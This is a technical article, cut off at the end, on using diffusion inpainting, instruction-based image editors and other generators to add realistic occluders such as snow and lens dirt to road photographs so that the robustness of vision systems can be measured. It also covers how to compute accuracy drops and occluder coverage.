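# Generating realistic occlusions with image models to test the robustness of computer vision

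## What an occlusion test measures, and why image generators came into it

A computer vision system identifies what camera images show, such as a pedestrian, a lane marking or a stop sign. It may do this well when the object is in plain view, but outdoors the view is often worse. After a storm, wet snow may cover half of a stop sign. A driver still recognizes it by the red, the corners and the two letters that show. Testers want to know whether a car's vision system still recognizes the sign too, and how much snow it takes to make the system fail. Photographs of snow-covered stop signs are hard to find, so testers have started using generative image models, which make pictures from a written description or another picture, to add snow to photographs of clean signs.

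In vision research, *occlusion* means that something hides part of an object from the camera. When snow covers part of a sign, the snow is the *occluder* and the sign, which the system should recognise, is the *target object*.

### Where the occluder lies

Snow, stickers and graffiti lie on the target object, a branch or a pole stands between the object and the camera, and dirt and water can sit on the lens. These occlusions behave differently as the car moves. Snow on a sign hides the same letters from every distance. A branch shifts across the sign as the car approaches and may no longer cover it after a few metres. Dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the picture while the street moves past, so in one drive it will cover part of almost everything.

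Engineers who work on car cameras call lens dirt *soiling*. The thesis *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) divides it into opaque soiling (mud, dust, snow) and translucent soiling (water). Objects can also be partly hidden when seen through the gaps in a fence or in foliage. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) call this diffuse occlusion in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, and they found that it can lower the recognition accuracy of models far more than that of people.

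Weather in the air differs from all of these. Fog washes out the whole scene, distant things most of all, and has no outline or position on the sign. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) lists some practical differences between weather and soiling: a cleaning system can spray dirt off a lens, the dirt mostly stays still from one frame to the next, and thick mud can block the camera completely. "Snow" can mean snow on the sign, on the lens or falling through the air. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) uses it only for precipitation and has a separate category, frost, for ice on a lens or window. Much of the published work on generated test images is about weather across a whole scene, so applying its results to a half-covered sign needs further argument.

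### The basic measurement

The tester runs the system on a set of clean photographs, runs it again on the same photographs with an occluder added, and subtracts. If $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on the clean images and $A_{\text{occ}}$ the accuracy on the occluded ones, then

$$\text{absolute drop} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{occ}}, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{occ}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

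Suppose one system reads 90 of 100 clean stop signs and 63 of the same signs with snow on them. Its absolute drop is 27 percentage points and its relative drop is 30%. A weaker system goes from 60 to 36, an absolute drop of 24 points and a relative drop of 40%. The weaker system looks more robust by absolute drop but less robust by relative drop. Both measures are valid, but a carmaker choosing between the two systems should also compare their scores on the snowy signs, 63 and 36.

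Publications do not always distinguish absolute from relative drops in score. Uřičář's team tested a network that assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or car. They scored it by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the correct ones. The score fell from 56.6 on clean images to 34.8 on soiled ones. The paper reports a drop of 21.8%, but this is the absolute drop in points, and the relative drop is 38.5%.

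An occlusion test should compare the same photographs with and without occlusion. In *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on fully visible signs and measured 95% accuracy on visible signs and 64% on signs behind real branches, billboards and similar objects. It is plausible that occlusion lowered accuracy, but the visible and occluded signs came from different photographs, so differences in distance, light and the mix of sign types may account for some of the 31-point gap.

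Testing only one amount of covering also reveals little, because a system's accuracy may hold up as more of the image is hidden and then collapse. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered pictures of 18 vehicle types with grey shapes in steps of 5% of the image, from nothing to everything. They averaged accuracy over the whole range and divided it by the clean accuracy, so that 100% would mean no loss. The pattern of an occluder mattered a lot, as well as its area. One model scored 81.1% with vertical bars and 60.4% with tiny dots representing snow, although both hid the same share of the picture at every step. With about 80% of the image hidden, that model's accuracy had fallen by 21.6 points with the bars and by 60.2 points with thin streaks representing rain. They ran each evaluation only once, but gaps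 of that size are unlikely to be noise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich give a good reason for subtracting the clean score. They built ImageNet-C, a test set of ordinary photographs with 15 kinds of computed damage at five severity levels. The network ResNet-50 did much better on it than the older AlexNet, with an error score of 76.7 on a scale that puts AlexNet at 100. But once they subtracted the errors each network already made on clean images, they found hardly any change in robustness from the older type of network to the newer, so ResNet's better score came from being better at recognising things in general.

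A drop in accuracy is also not necessarily a fault in the model. Kassaw and colleagues point out that even an ideal recogniser might lose accuracy, because snow removes information. They count a model as robust if its accuracy doesn't fall much faster than the ideal recogniser's would. Nobody knows what the ideal recogniser would score, so they had 20 people classify occluded images as a stand-in.

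### Occluders made by hand

Early artificial occluders were plain. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and watched how a classifier's output changed with the square's position. They wanted to find out whether the classifier relied on the object or on its surroundings. A blank square is fine for that, but it is a poor substitute for snow or leaves. It only removes information, whereas a real branch also adds edges, colours and texture that a network may mistake for part of something else. Zhu and colleagues made the same distinction in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019). After testing people and networks on heavily covered objects, they concluded that coping with uniform masks does not entail coping with real occlusion. Van Woerden and colleagues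 criticise rectangular masks on similar grounds. Their own bars and dots have better shapes but are still filled with flat grey.

Pasting in a picture of a real object gives the occluder some texture. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) used photographs of vehicles covered by white patches, random noise, textures or cut-out objects, which hid 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of the vehicle. They considered such tests reasonable but insufficient, and compiled a second set from photographs of real occlusions. They suggest that occluders are hard to simulate because they vary so much in appearance and shape. Pasted occluders are still in use. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) reports robustness on OccludedPASCAL3D+, a test set with the same three occlusion ranges.

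Pasting also has a technical flaw. The cut-out doesn't match the scene's lighting and leaves a faint seam around its edge, which networks pick up on. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert, 2017) showed this for training data. A detector trained on plainly pasted objects scored 65.9 on real kitchen scenes in mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100. Training on several versions of each scene, with the edges softened in different ways so that the seam was no longer a useful clue, raised the score to 73.7. If a network is as sensitive to seams during a test, part of the measured drop might come from the seam rather than the occlusion.

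Gimaletdinova and colleagues tried the crudest version on road signs, using a short program to lay squares and stripes over clean photographs. Networks trained on these images got only 55% to 82% of real occluded signs right. This result is also about training, but it gives little reason to trust squares and stripes as a test.

Rule-based augmentation, which adds effects through fixed image operations, goes further by imitating particular substances. The snow, frost and fog in ImageNet-C are examples, and programmers can get similar effects from free software libraries. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) compared two such libraries with generative models on weather in driving scenes. They note that the libraries cannot produce reflections on a wet road or snow piled up where it would naturally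 collect. The second failing is more serious for signs, because a rule that scatters white dots does not take ledges or rims into account.

Hand-coded dirt is nevertheless still in use. In October 2025 Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Occluded nuScenes*, released an altered version of nuScenes, a public collection of labelled driving recordings from six cameras, five radars and a laser scanner. On the camera images they put dirt, water blur, scratches and a haze based on real soiling patterns. For the dirt, their program divides the image into a 10 × 10 grid, scatters patches in each cell, makes them stronger where the image is bright, and adds three randomly scaled and rotated layers $M_k$ to the original image $I$:

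$$I'(x,y) = \min\!\Big(\max\!\big(I(x,y) + \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{2} M_k(x,y),\ 0\big),\ 255\Big).$$

The outer functions only keep each pixel within the range that an image file allows. The opacity $\alpha$ and the density of the patches together set the three severity levels, which are light (0.1), moderate (0.2) and heavy (0.3).

The seemingly even steps between levels have uneven effects. Kumar and colleagues also computed how far each level lowered structural similarity, a score that equals 1 when two images are identical. Dirt lowered it by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88. Water blur, at the same three opacities, lowered it by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45, so light and moderate blur are nearly the same test. "Moderate" therefore names a program setting and does not specify coverage, the share of the target object's pixels that the occluder hides.

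They then ran three driving models on the altered data:

| Model | Task | Clean | Occluded | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBEV | finding vehicle areas | 47.4 | 34.3 | 13.1 | 27.6% |
| BEVCar | mapping the road layout | 70.9 | 60.1 | 10.8 | 15.2% |
| BEVFusion | detecting objects in 3D | 56.6 | 48.6 | 8.0 | 14.1% |

The tasks and scores differ from row to row, so the table does not show which model is the most robust. It also does not separate the effect of dirt from the other effects in the dataset, which include simulated faults in the radars and the laser scanner. It does show that computed occlusions can cause sizeable losses in performance. It is unclear whether real ones would cause the same losses, and Kumar and colleagues say that their occlusions approximate real ones without fully replicating them. The method's advantages are that anyone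 can rerun it with the same settings and that nothing outside the formula changes the picture.

### Occluders from a generator

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2017) described an early method for generating occluders with a neural network in *Learning Robust Object Recognition Using Composed Scenes from Generative Models*. They joined a classifier for 100 kinds of object to a generator network, which turns a list of numbers into a picture. Then they adjusted the numbers to maximize the classifier's response for one chosen class. They made 20 such pictures per class, scaled them and pasted them at random positions over photographs of other objects.

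Their main aim was to train a more robust network, but they also used the images for testing. The ordinary classifier was right on 83.2% of clean images, 43.3% when the pasted picture took up 20% of the box around the object, and 15.6% when it took up 30%, a relative drop of 81% from the clean score. A network trained on occluded images was right on 43.4% at the 30% level, but its clean score was lower, at 70.1%.

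An 81% loss is large for occluders that cover less than a third of the box, but it probably overstates the effect of an ordinary obstruction. These occluders were found by searching for the images that most strongly activated the same classifier, so each one pushed it toward a wrong answer as well as hiding part of the object. The generator also had no access to the photograph its picture would be pasted onto, so the results still had the visible seams and mismatched lighting of cut and paste.

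Two years later Uřičář and colleagues had a generator look at the photograph. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from made ones. Theirs learned to turn clean camera images into soiled ones. It also altered the rest of the scene a little, which would have spoiled the comparison. So they had another network find the soiled region, and kept the generated pixels only there:

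$$\hat{I} = (1-m)\,I + m\,I_s.$$

Here $I$ is the clean photograph, $I_s$ is the generated soiled version, and $m$ is a mask with values from 0 (keep the photograph) to 1 (use the dirt). The mask has intermediate values at its edges because real dirt on a lens has blurred edges. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, guided by text or an image. In inpainting, they fill a marked region and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged.

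Much of the appeal of image generators comes from the difficulty of collecting real cases. To photograph real soiling, Uřičář's team had to dirty a lens, send a driver out for a while, and repeat. They had no clean version of the same moment, so they could not measure what the dirt had done. When a generated occluder is added to an existing image, the original serves as the clean version. The image also doesn't need a new label, because a stop sign with snow on it is still a stop sign, at least as long as a person could still tell.

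Image generators are also attractive because they can produce rare conditions. Gimaletdinova and colleagues had volunteers take 5,746 photographs of 26 sign types. The number of occluded examples per type ranged from 7 to 1,243, and the researchers dropped more than half the types from their experiments for lack of data. With a generator, a tester can write "wet snow over the lower half of the sign" and have a hundred versions within hours. Ruck and colleagues add that developers of safety-critical systems often have to test before they have any field data.

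Generated images are useful for these tests only if they are realistic and if a drop in performance measured on them also occurs in photographs of real occlusions and in physical trials with a real occluder in front of a camera. Ruck and colleagues question whether synthetic weather images are realistic, and warn that behaviour under synthetic conditions may not predict behaviour under real ones.

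The results of Uřičář and colleagues suggest that generated images can look real and still be less useful than real ones for training. When they showed people a mixture of real and generated soiling, the non-experts could not tell which was which. Yet a dirt-detection network trained only on 8,000 generated images scored 47.41% on real images, against 73.95% for one trained on 8,000 real images. Adding the generated images to the real ones raised the score to 91.71%. Uřičář's team attributed the weak result to the generator's failure to capture the full range of real dirt, a gap that nobody can see by looking at one picture at a time.

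## How an image model paints an occluder into a photograph

A tester might have a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel photograph of a street with a clean stop sign 160 pixels high, and want to add wet snow to the upper part of the sign without changing anything else. The tester can mark the region for an inpainting model to fill in, or describe the change in writing to an instruction editor. Other options are to generate the snow as a separate picture and lay it over the sign, or to use an older kind of network that turns clean photographs into dirty ones. Diffusion models now make most of these edits.

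### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Training begins with real photographs, which a program ruins by adding noise. Lee, Benes and Yeh (2026), in *Tuning-Free Amodal Segmentation via the Occlusion-Free Bias of Inpainting Models*, give the usual formula:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon .$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.81, the mixture is 0.9 times the picture plus about 0.44 times the noise, and a stop sign is still easy to see. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01, the mixture is 0.1 times the picture plus 0.995 times the noise, and the sign is no longer visible.

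A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy picture and the step number, and training adjusts it until it predicts the added noise well, usually by minimising the squared error $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2$. Anyone who knows the noise can rearrange the first formula to recover the picture, so a prediction of the noise is also a guess at the clean picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

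At high noise this guess is blurry, because many different photographs could have produced the same noisy picture. So the sampling program uses the guess only to compute a slightly less noisy picture, then runs the network on that and repeats. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise. The early steps settle the layout and the main colours, and the later ones add texture.

Text enters as an additional input. During training the network also sees captions, so it learns to predict noise given a description $c$. To make the description count for more, the program runs the network with and without it at each step and exaggerates the difference, a method called classifier-free guidance:

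$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing).$$

If the prediction at some point is 0.5 with the prompt "wet snow" and 0.4 without it, a strength of $w=2$ gives 0.7. Stronger guidance can give worse results. In *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a model that repaints traffic signs in road photographs, and tried strengths from 2 to 6 (software usually states the strength as $1+w$). Strengths of 2.5 to 3 worked best, but they warn that the best values depend on how the model was trained, so someone painting snow would have to run their own trials.

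In most of these models, an encoder first compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the *latent* space. The model does all its noising and denoising there, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the open model that Li's team started from, compresses a 512 × 512 picture into a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, which is 48 times fewer values. Each cell stands for a patch of 8 × 8 pixels.

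That is a problem for small signs. In TT100K, a public collection of Chinese road photographs, 46.3% of the labelled signs have a short side of less than 32 pixels, which would span fewer than four cells. Li and colleagues therefore cut out a square three times as wide as the sign and resize it to 512 × 512. For the 160-pixel stop sign, the crop is 480 pixels wide, and resizing makes the sign about 171 pixels, or 21 cells, across. A 32-pixel sign also spans 21 cells after resizing, although enlarging it adds no detail that the camera did not record.

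### Inpainting: snow inside a mask

An inpainting model takes the crop, a mask and a prompt. The mask $M$ is 1 where snow may appear and 0 elsewhere. For the stop sign, the tester masks the upper 40% of the octagon, with a ragged lower edge, and a few pixels above the rim so that snow can pile up there. The letters on an American stop sign fill roughly the middle third of its height, so the mask covers about the top fifth of the letters. A suitable prompt is "wet, clinging snow, overcast daylight".

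An ordinary diffusion model can inpaint if the sampling program corrects it at every step:

$$\hat{x}_{t-1} = M\odot\tilde{x}_{t-1} + (1-M)\odot x_{t-1}.$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel (or cell by cell, in latent space), $\tilde{x}_{t-1}$ is what the model has just produced, and $x_{t-1}$ is the original photograph with the amount of noise that belongs to that step. The program therefore replaces whatever the model drew outside the mask with the noised photograph. The noise is necessary because the network was trained only on pictures that are equally noisy all over. At the next step, the network's input contains the real red metal and grey sky next to the half-formed snow, so its prediction for the snow depends on them. This is the main advantage over pasting in a cut-out, which keeps the lighting of the picture it came from.

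Other models have had extra training in filling masked areas. The inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives nine numbers per cell instead of four: the four noisy ones, one for the mask, and four for the photograph with the masked part blanked out.

With either method, the model starts without information about what was under the mask. This doesn't matter where the snow is solid, but if the model leaves a gap, it has to make up the part of the sign that shows through, including the tops of letters. The simplest precaution is to draw the mask no larger than the intended snow.

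Another option is to keep some of the original photograph. Lee and colleagues, who used inpainting to work out the full outlines of partly hidden objects, mixed the result of each step with the noised original in a 30:70 ratio. Without this mixing, their score on one set of photographs fell from 76.5 to 38.9 out of 100. For snow, the mixing would help any visible letter tops line up with the rest, but it would probably also leave the letters faintly visible through snow that should be opaque.

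After the last step, the decoder turns the grid back into a picture, and the tester shrinks it from 512 to 480 pixels and pastes it into the photograph. Li and colleagues paste the whole crop. Pasting only the masked area, with its edge softened over a few pixels, as Uřičář's team did for lens dirt, is better for an occlusion test because encoding and decoding slightly alter even the parts that the model was meant to leave unchanged. The lower four fifths of the letters, the pole and the street then remain the camera's original pixels, except within the softened edge.

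The model paints the snow described in the prompt inside the area marked by the mask. Changing the random starting noise produces different snow in the same area, so one photograph can yield a hundred variants. Additional inputs allow finer control. Li and colleagues give their model a flat drawing of the desired sign, tilted to match the photograph, and a second drawing in the colours measured on the original sign. Without the second drawing, the share of signs showing the right number fell from 91.1% to 66.1%.

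Gannamaneni, Klein and colleagues, in *Exploiting CLIP Self-Consistency to Automate Image Augmentation for Safety Critical Scenarios*, painted pedestrians into street photographs and used stick-figure drawings to set their poses. The prompts specified age, sex, skin colour, shirt colour and action. People checked a tenth of the 1,439 pictures and found that 69.23% of those matched the prompt. An automatic filter, which kept a picture only if an image classifier recognised every requested attribute, raised this to 87.5% but discarded more than half of the pictures. The 87.5% is based on about 65 checked pictures, so it could easily be several points off. Someone who prompts for an occluder such as "wet snow" should also expect a good share of the pictures to show something else, although this study tested only pedestrians.

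### Where inpainting goes wrong

Lee and colleagues noticed that inpainting models have an "occlusion-free bias", meaning that the object they paint into a mask is almost always whole, with nothing in front of it. When prompted for a tree in a region crossed by a fence, a model puts the tree in front of the fence, although the tree could equally go behind it.

They used this bias to find the full outline of a half-hidden object. They had a model repaint the object, which usually came out complete, and traced the result. Over five test sets, their outlines overlapped the true ones by 71.0% on average, compared with 65.7% for a system trained for this task on more than 800,000 picture pairs and 59.4% for a standard outlining program that does not restore the hidden part. On street scenes, their method scored 60.4% and the trained system 39.2%, but the trained system scored higher on three other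 sets, on two of them by less than half a point. These results are good evidence that inpainting models can complete hidden objects, but only indirect evidence of how strong the bias is. The team showed the bias itself only in example pictures, without counting how often it occurs, and chose its masks and settings to encourage completion.

Because the model tends to paint whole objects, the wording of the prompt matters for the stop sign. If the prompt is "a stop sign covered in snow", the model may restore the clean red top of the octagon. "Wet snow" names only the occluder, so the bias helps, because the snow should be in front. A branch is harder because it will hang in the air if the model fits a complete branch inside the mask, so the mask should probably extend to a tree or to the edge of the photograph.

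Lettering is a weak point too. Li and colleagues had eight models repaint 5,182 signs from TT100K, most of them speed limits, and used a text-reading program to check the numbers. They also measured how far the colours shifted from the original sign, on a scale where people start to notice a difference at about 5. The table leaves out two older models that take no text prompt. They mostly erased the sign and filled the space with background, so they would be no use for painting snow.

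| Model | Number exactly right | Colour difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 Inpainting | 20.7% | 23.4 |
| PowerPaint v2 | 23.2% | 26.1 |
| BrushNet | 13.9% | 22.1 |
| ASUKA | 0.8% | 17.1 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 44.2% | 16.8 |
| Li and colleagues' model | 91.1% | 12.4 |

The comparison favours the last row, because Li's team trained their model on 1.67 million signs and ran the others as released. Repainting an entire sign is also harder than covering part of one. Still, FLUX.1 Fill is a large general-purpose model, and it got more than half of the numbers wrong. Every model in the table missed the original colours by a noticeable amount.

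The specialised model also made mistakes. It sometimes added a line of meaningless small print under the number, apparently because some real signs in its training data have small print there. On signs seen from a steep angle, three-digit numbers came out squashed or missing a digit. When the original sign was faded, dirty or half in shadow, the program measured its colours wrongly and gave the whole new sign a colour cast. The model handles only round and triangular signs, so these results don't cover stop signs directly. But similar errors could appear on a stop sign wherever the mask includes lettering that the snow fails to cover. The colour errors also suggest checking that snow added to a photograph taken at dusk isn't as white as it would be at noon.

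Li and colleagues found an easy way to catch incorrect numbers on signs, which is to check the text-reading program's confidence. It averaged 0.988 on correct signs and 0.328 on incorrect ones. The check is less useful for snow, which lowers the confidence even when the image model has painted it perfectly.

### Editing by written instruction

An instruction editor takes the photograph and a request such as "put wet snow on the upper part of the stop sign", and returns a complete new picture without needing a mask. Developers train such models on examples consisting of a picture, an instruction and the edited picture. Because the model has the whole sign as input, it can in principle copy any letter tops that remain visible, which an inpainting model would have to generate from scratch.

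The result has to follow both the photograph and the request, and these pull in different directions. InstructPix2Pix, an early editor of this kind that Brooks, Holynski and Efros published in 2023, has a separate guidance strength for each:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,I,\varnothing)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\big] + s_T\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,I,T)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,I,\varnothing)\big].$$

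$I$ is the photograph and $T$ is the instruction. The first bracket is the change in the prediction when the network receives the photograph, and the second is the further change when it also receives the instruction. Raising $s_I$ keeps the output closer to the photograph, but if it is too high, the snow may be thin or missing. Raising $s_T$ adds more snow, but eventually some of it will appear on the road and the trees.

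The drawback is that the model decides how far the edit extends. Li and colleagues left two well-known instruction editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, out of their comparison because neither takes a mask, so neither can guarantee that the rest of the picture stays the same. A tester can undo some of the unwanted changes by outlining the new snow, with a segmentation program or by hand, and pasting only that part into the original. This works only if the editor hasn't shifted or enlarged the sign. A change of even a few pixels will leave bits of the displaced rim and letters in the pasted snow.

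### What the current editors do with a mask

Several commercial editors now let users mark a region as well as give instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced two models for developers, Flare and Sunburst, and promised more precise editing (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). According to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), Flare is built for speed and Sunburst for detailed work, and developers can now also draw on a picture to show where to make a change. A new complexity setting controls how much the model plans before generating, and OpenAI recommends the low setting for most edits.

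Midjourney began a public test of its V8.2 edit model in August. gen-ai.news' *Edit Model for V8* (2026) lists written instructions, inpainting and up to four reference pictures among the model's features. Ideogram advertises that edits by version 4.6 of its model leave the rest of the image untouched. A tester can check this by subtracting the original image from the edited one outside the mask.

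With OpenAI's models, the tester uploads the photograph together with a mask image. According to OpenAI's *Create image edit*, the model edits the fully transparent parts of the mask, and a request can't combine a mask with drawn markings. A post in *Gpt-image-1 problems with mask edits*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the opposite rule, that transparent parts are kept. A tester who followed that post would have the model repaint the street and leave the sign unoccluded.

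A mask of this kind may not be a hard boundary. *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, another thread on the forum, quotes OpenAI's guide as saying that an earlier model, gpt-image-1, used the mask as guidance and might not follow its exact shape. The post with the reversed rule adds that gpt-image-1 handled masks in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and sometimes regenerated most of the image. On a sign 160 pixels high, one block is a tenth of the height, enough to move the snow line noticeably. APIYI's *mask editing*, a reseller's guide to the later gpt-image-2, also warns that the mask is not a hard crop and recommends pasting the original pixels back. Images 2.6 may well follow masks more closely, but pasting the pixels back takes very little work and makes the question much less important.

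Two limits on output size can also spoil a test. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* requires both sides of the output to be multiples of 16 pixels and the total to be at least 655,360 pixels. The full 1,920 × 1,080 photograph fails because 1,080 is not a multiple of 16, and the 480-pixel crop is too small. Doubling the crop to 960 × 960 satisfies both rules.

OpenAI's *Image generation* explains that when a developer uses the image model through one of the company's chat models, the chat model automatically rewrites the prompt. The rewritten prompt comes back with the picture, and a tester should save it because the chat model may have expanded "wet snow" into a longer description that includes other weather.

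### Making the snow separately

A tester can generate the occluder alone and place it on the photograph with ordinary graphics operations, instead of having a model alter the photograph. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT Image 2.5 includes an option for a transparent background. With it, the tester can ask for "a ragged band of wet snow seen from the front, overcast light" and receive a picture with a colour $F$ and an opacity $\alpha$ at every pixel.

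The snow then has to fit the angle of the sign. If the sign is turned away from the camera, its far side looks shorter. The tester marks four points on a flat drawing of an octagon and the same four points in the photograph, which is enough to fix the perspective mapping between them:

$$x' = \frac{h_1x+h_2y+h_3}{h_7x+h_8y+1},\qquad y' = \frac{h_4x+h_5y+h_6}{h_7x+h_8y+1}.$$

There are eight unknown numbers, and each pair of points supplies two equations. The program draws the snow on the flat octagon, applies the mapping, and blends the result into the photograph:

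$$I' = \alpha F + (1-\alpha)\,s\,I .$$

The factor $s$ darkens the photograph where the snow casts a shadow. It is 1 where there is no shadow, and might be 0.7 in a thin, blurred line under the snow on a sunny day. If the opacity at the thin edge of the snow is 0.8, the snow has a brightness of 230, and the red metal under it has a brightness of 120, the new value is 0.8 × 230 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 120, or about 201. Under an overcast sky the shadow almost disappears. A branch is harder to paint than snow, because its shadow falls some distance away and may miss the sign.

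This method gives the most control. The opacity layer records exactly which pixels the snow covers, nothing else in the photograph changes, and the tester can put the same snow on a hundred signs or slide it down a few pixels at a time. Its weakness, as with other cut-outs, is that the snow keeps the lighting it was generated with and follows the sign's rim only as closely as the tester fits it.

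It is hard to say how much that matters, but Li and colleagues have some related evidence from training. They trained sign detectors on real photographs plus artificial examples of rare signs, either pasted in or painted by their diffusion model. With all the real data available, the detection score for the rare signs was 0.672 without artificial examples, 0.808 with pasting and 0.829 with the diffusion model. With only a tenth of the real data, pasting and the diffusion model were level. The test set had just 84 rare signs, so small differences mean little, but pasting clearly achieved most of the gain. On an average that gave every type of rare sign equal weight, the diffusion model had a larger lead, 0.825 to 0.702. Li's team thinks this is because a pasted patch is flat and doesn't adapt to the light, which matters more for complicated symbols.

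### Translating clean photographs into dirty ones

Before diffusion models, the usual tool was a generative adversarial network like the one Uřičář's team trained on lens dirt. The developer collects a set of clean photographs $x$ and a set of dirty ones $y$, which needn't show the same scenes. The discriminator $D$, the network that the generator $G$ has to fool, gives every picture a score, which should be 1 for real dirty photographs and 0 for generated ones. In one common version, the two networks minimise these quantities in turn:

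$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\big[D(G(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(D(y)-1)^2\big],\qquad L_G = \mathbb{E}\big[(D(G(x))-1)^2\big].$$

The trained generator takes a photograph and returns the same scene with dirt. It takes no prompt, so the dirt it produces depends on the dirty photographs in the training set. The generator also learns every other difference between the clean and dirty photographs. Pizzati, Cerri and de Charette (2020), in *Model-based occlusion disentanglement for image-to-image translation*, studied this with rain. The rainy photographs had wet roads, grey skies and drops on the lens, and ordinary translation networks mixed these together. They tended to put drops in the same places each time, often over trees and buildings. Trees and buildings look much alike in clear and rainy weather, so adding drops there is an easy way to fool the discriminator.

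Their solution was to take the drops out of the generator's hands. A separate formula draws artificial drops on the generator's output before the discriminator sees it. Since the drops are already there, the generator gains little by adding its own and learns only the wet road and grey sky. Afterwards the tester can leave the drops out, or add them with any size, position and focus:

$$y = \alpha\,G(x) + (1-\alpha)\,O(G(x), w, z).$$

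Here $\alpha$ is the share of the scene that shows through unchanged, $O$ draws the drops, $w$ holds their physical properties, and $z$ holds their random positions. A raindrop bends light, so $O$ fills each drop with colours from elsewhere in the scene, and the street appears upside down in it, as in a real drop.

The most important property is the blur, because a drop on the lens is usually out of focus. Pizzati and colleagues estimated it automatically. They trained a discriminator to tell clear photographs from rainy ones and froze it. They then drew drops on clear photographs and adjusted the blur to get the discriminator's highest score for resemblance to rainy photographs. They tested the method on recordings from a pair of cameras, one of which was continuously sprayed with water. The estimated blur of 3.87 made the artificial pictures closer to the real ones than any of the five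 other values they tried, which ranged from 0 to 10. On artificial drops with a known blur, the average error was about 1%.

The same approach works for lens dirt, with opaque brown patches in place of the refracting drops. But the developer has to know what kind of occluder the photographs contain. When Pizzati and colleagues trained on the raindrop recordings with the formula for dirt, the distance from the real pictures rose from 135 to 335. With the formula for a fence, it rose to 949.

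This is the least practical method for adding snow to a stop sign. A translation network would need a large set of photographs of snowy signs, which are scarce. Winter street scenes are easier to find, but a network trained on them would also learn to whiten the road, the roofs and the parked cars.

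## How much is covered, and whether the label still holds

If a prompt asks for snow over 30% of a stop sign, the snow in the generated image may cover a tenth of the sign or half of it. Diffusion models don't calculate coverage as they generate an image, so the tester has to measure it afterwards and file each image under the measured value.

### Measuring coverage

Let $T$ be the set of pixels that belong to the sign and $O$ the set of pixels that the snow hides. Then

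$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O\cap T|}{|T|}.$$

Snow on the pole or in front of the sky is in $O$ but not in $T$, so it doesn't count toward coverage. An octagon that measures $d$ pixels between opposite flat sides has an area of $2(\sqrt2-1)d^2$, or about $0.828\,d^2$. A sign 120 pixels across therefore has about 11,930 pixels, and snow on 3,580 of them covers 30% of the sign.

The outline of the sign should come from the clean photograph. A program that outlines the sign in the edited picture may exclude the snow-covered part, which makes the coverage look close to zero.

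Finding the snow is harder. The quickest way is to assume it fills the mask the tester gave the model. A mask over the top 40% of the sign's height covers about 4,520 pixels, or 38% of the sign's area. If the snow stops short of the mask's lower edge and fills only 3,580 pixels, the mask overstates the coverage by eight percentage points. An editor that treats masks as guidance can also put snow below that edge, and the mask then understates the coverage. Across the middle of the sign, each extra row of snow adds one percentage point, so snow that extends 16 pixels too low adds 16 points.

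Another way is to subtract the original photograph from the edited one and count every pixel that changed by more than a threshold, such as 20 brightness levels out of 255. This works wherever the model put the snow, except on the white letters and border, where snow changes the pixels very little. It also counts shadows as snow. A shadow that darkens red metal from 120 to 84 passes the threshold, although the metal is still visible. If the model moved the sign by a pixel or two, the edges of all the letters are counted as well.

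A segmentation program, which outlines objects or materials in a picture, can detect snow directly in the edited picture. It ignores shadows and small shifts, but may mistake the white letters for snow or miss the thin, half-transparent edge. For partly transparent occluders, it is better to add up the occluder's opacity $\alpha$ over the sign's pixels and divide by $|T|$, so that a pixel under half-transparent slush counts as half a pixel.

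When snow is generated as a separate layer, its coverage is known, so running the other methods of estimating coverage on a few dozen such images will show their error.

### The same coverage in different places

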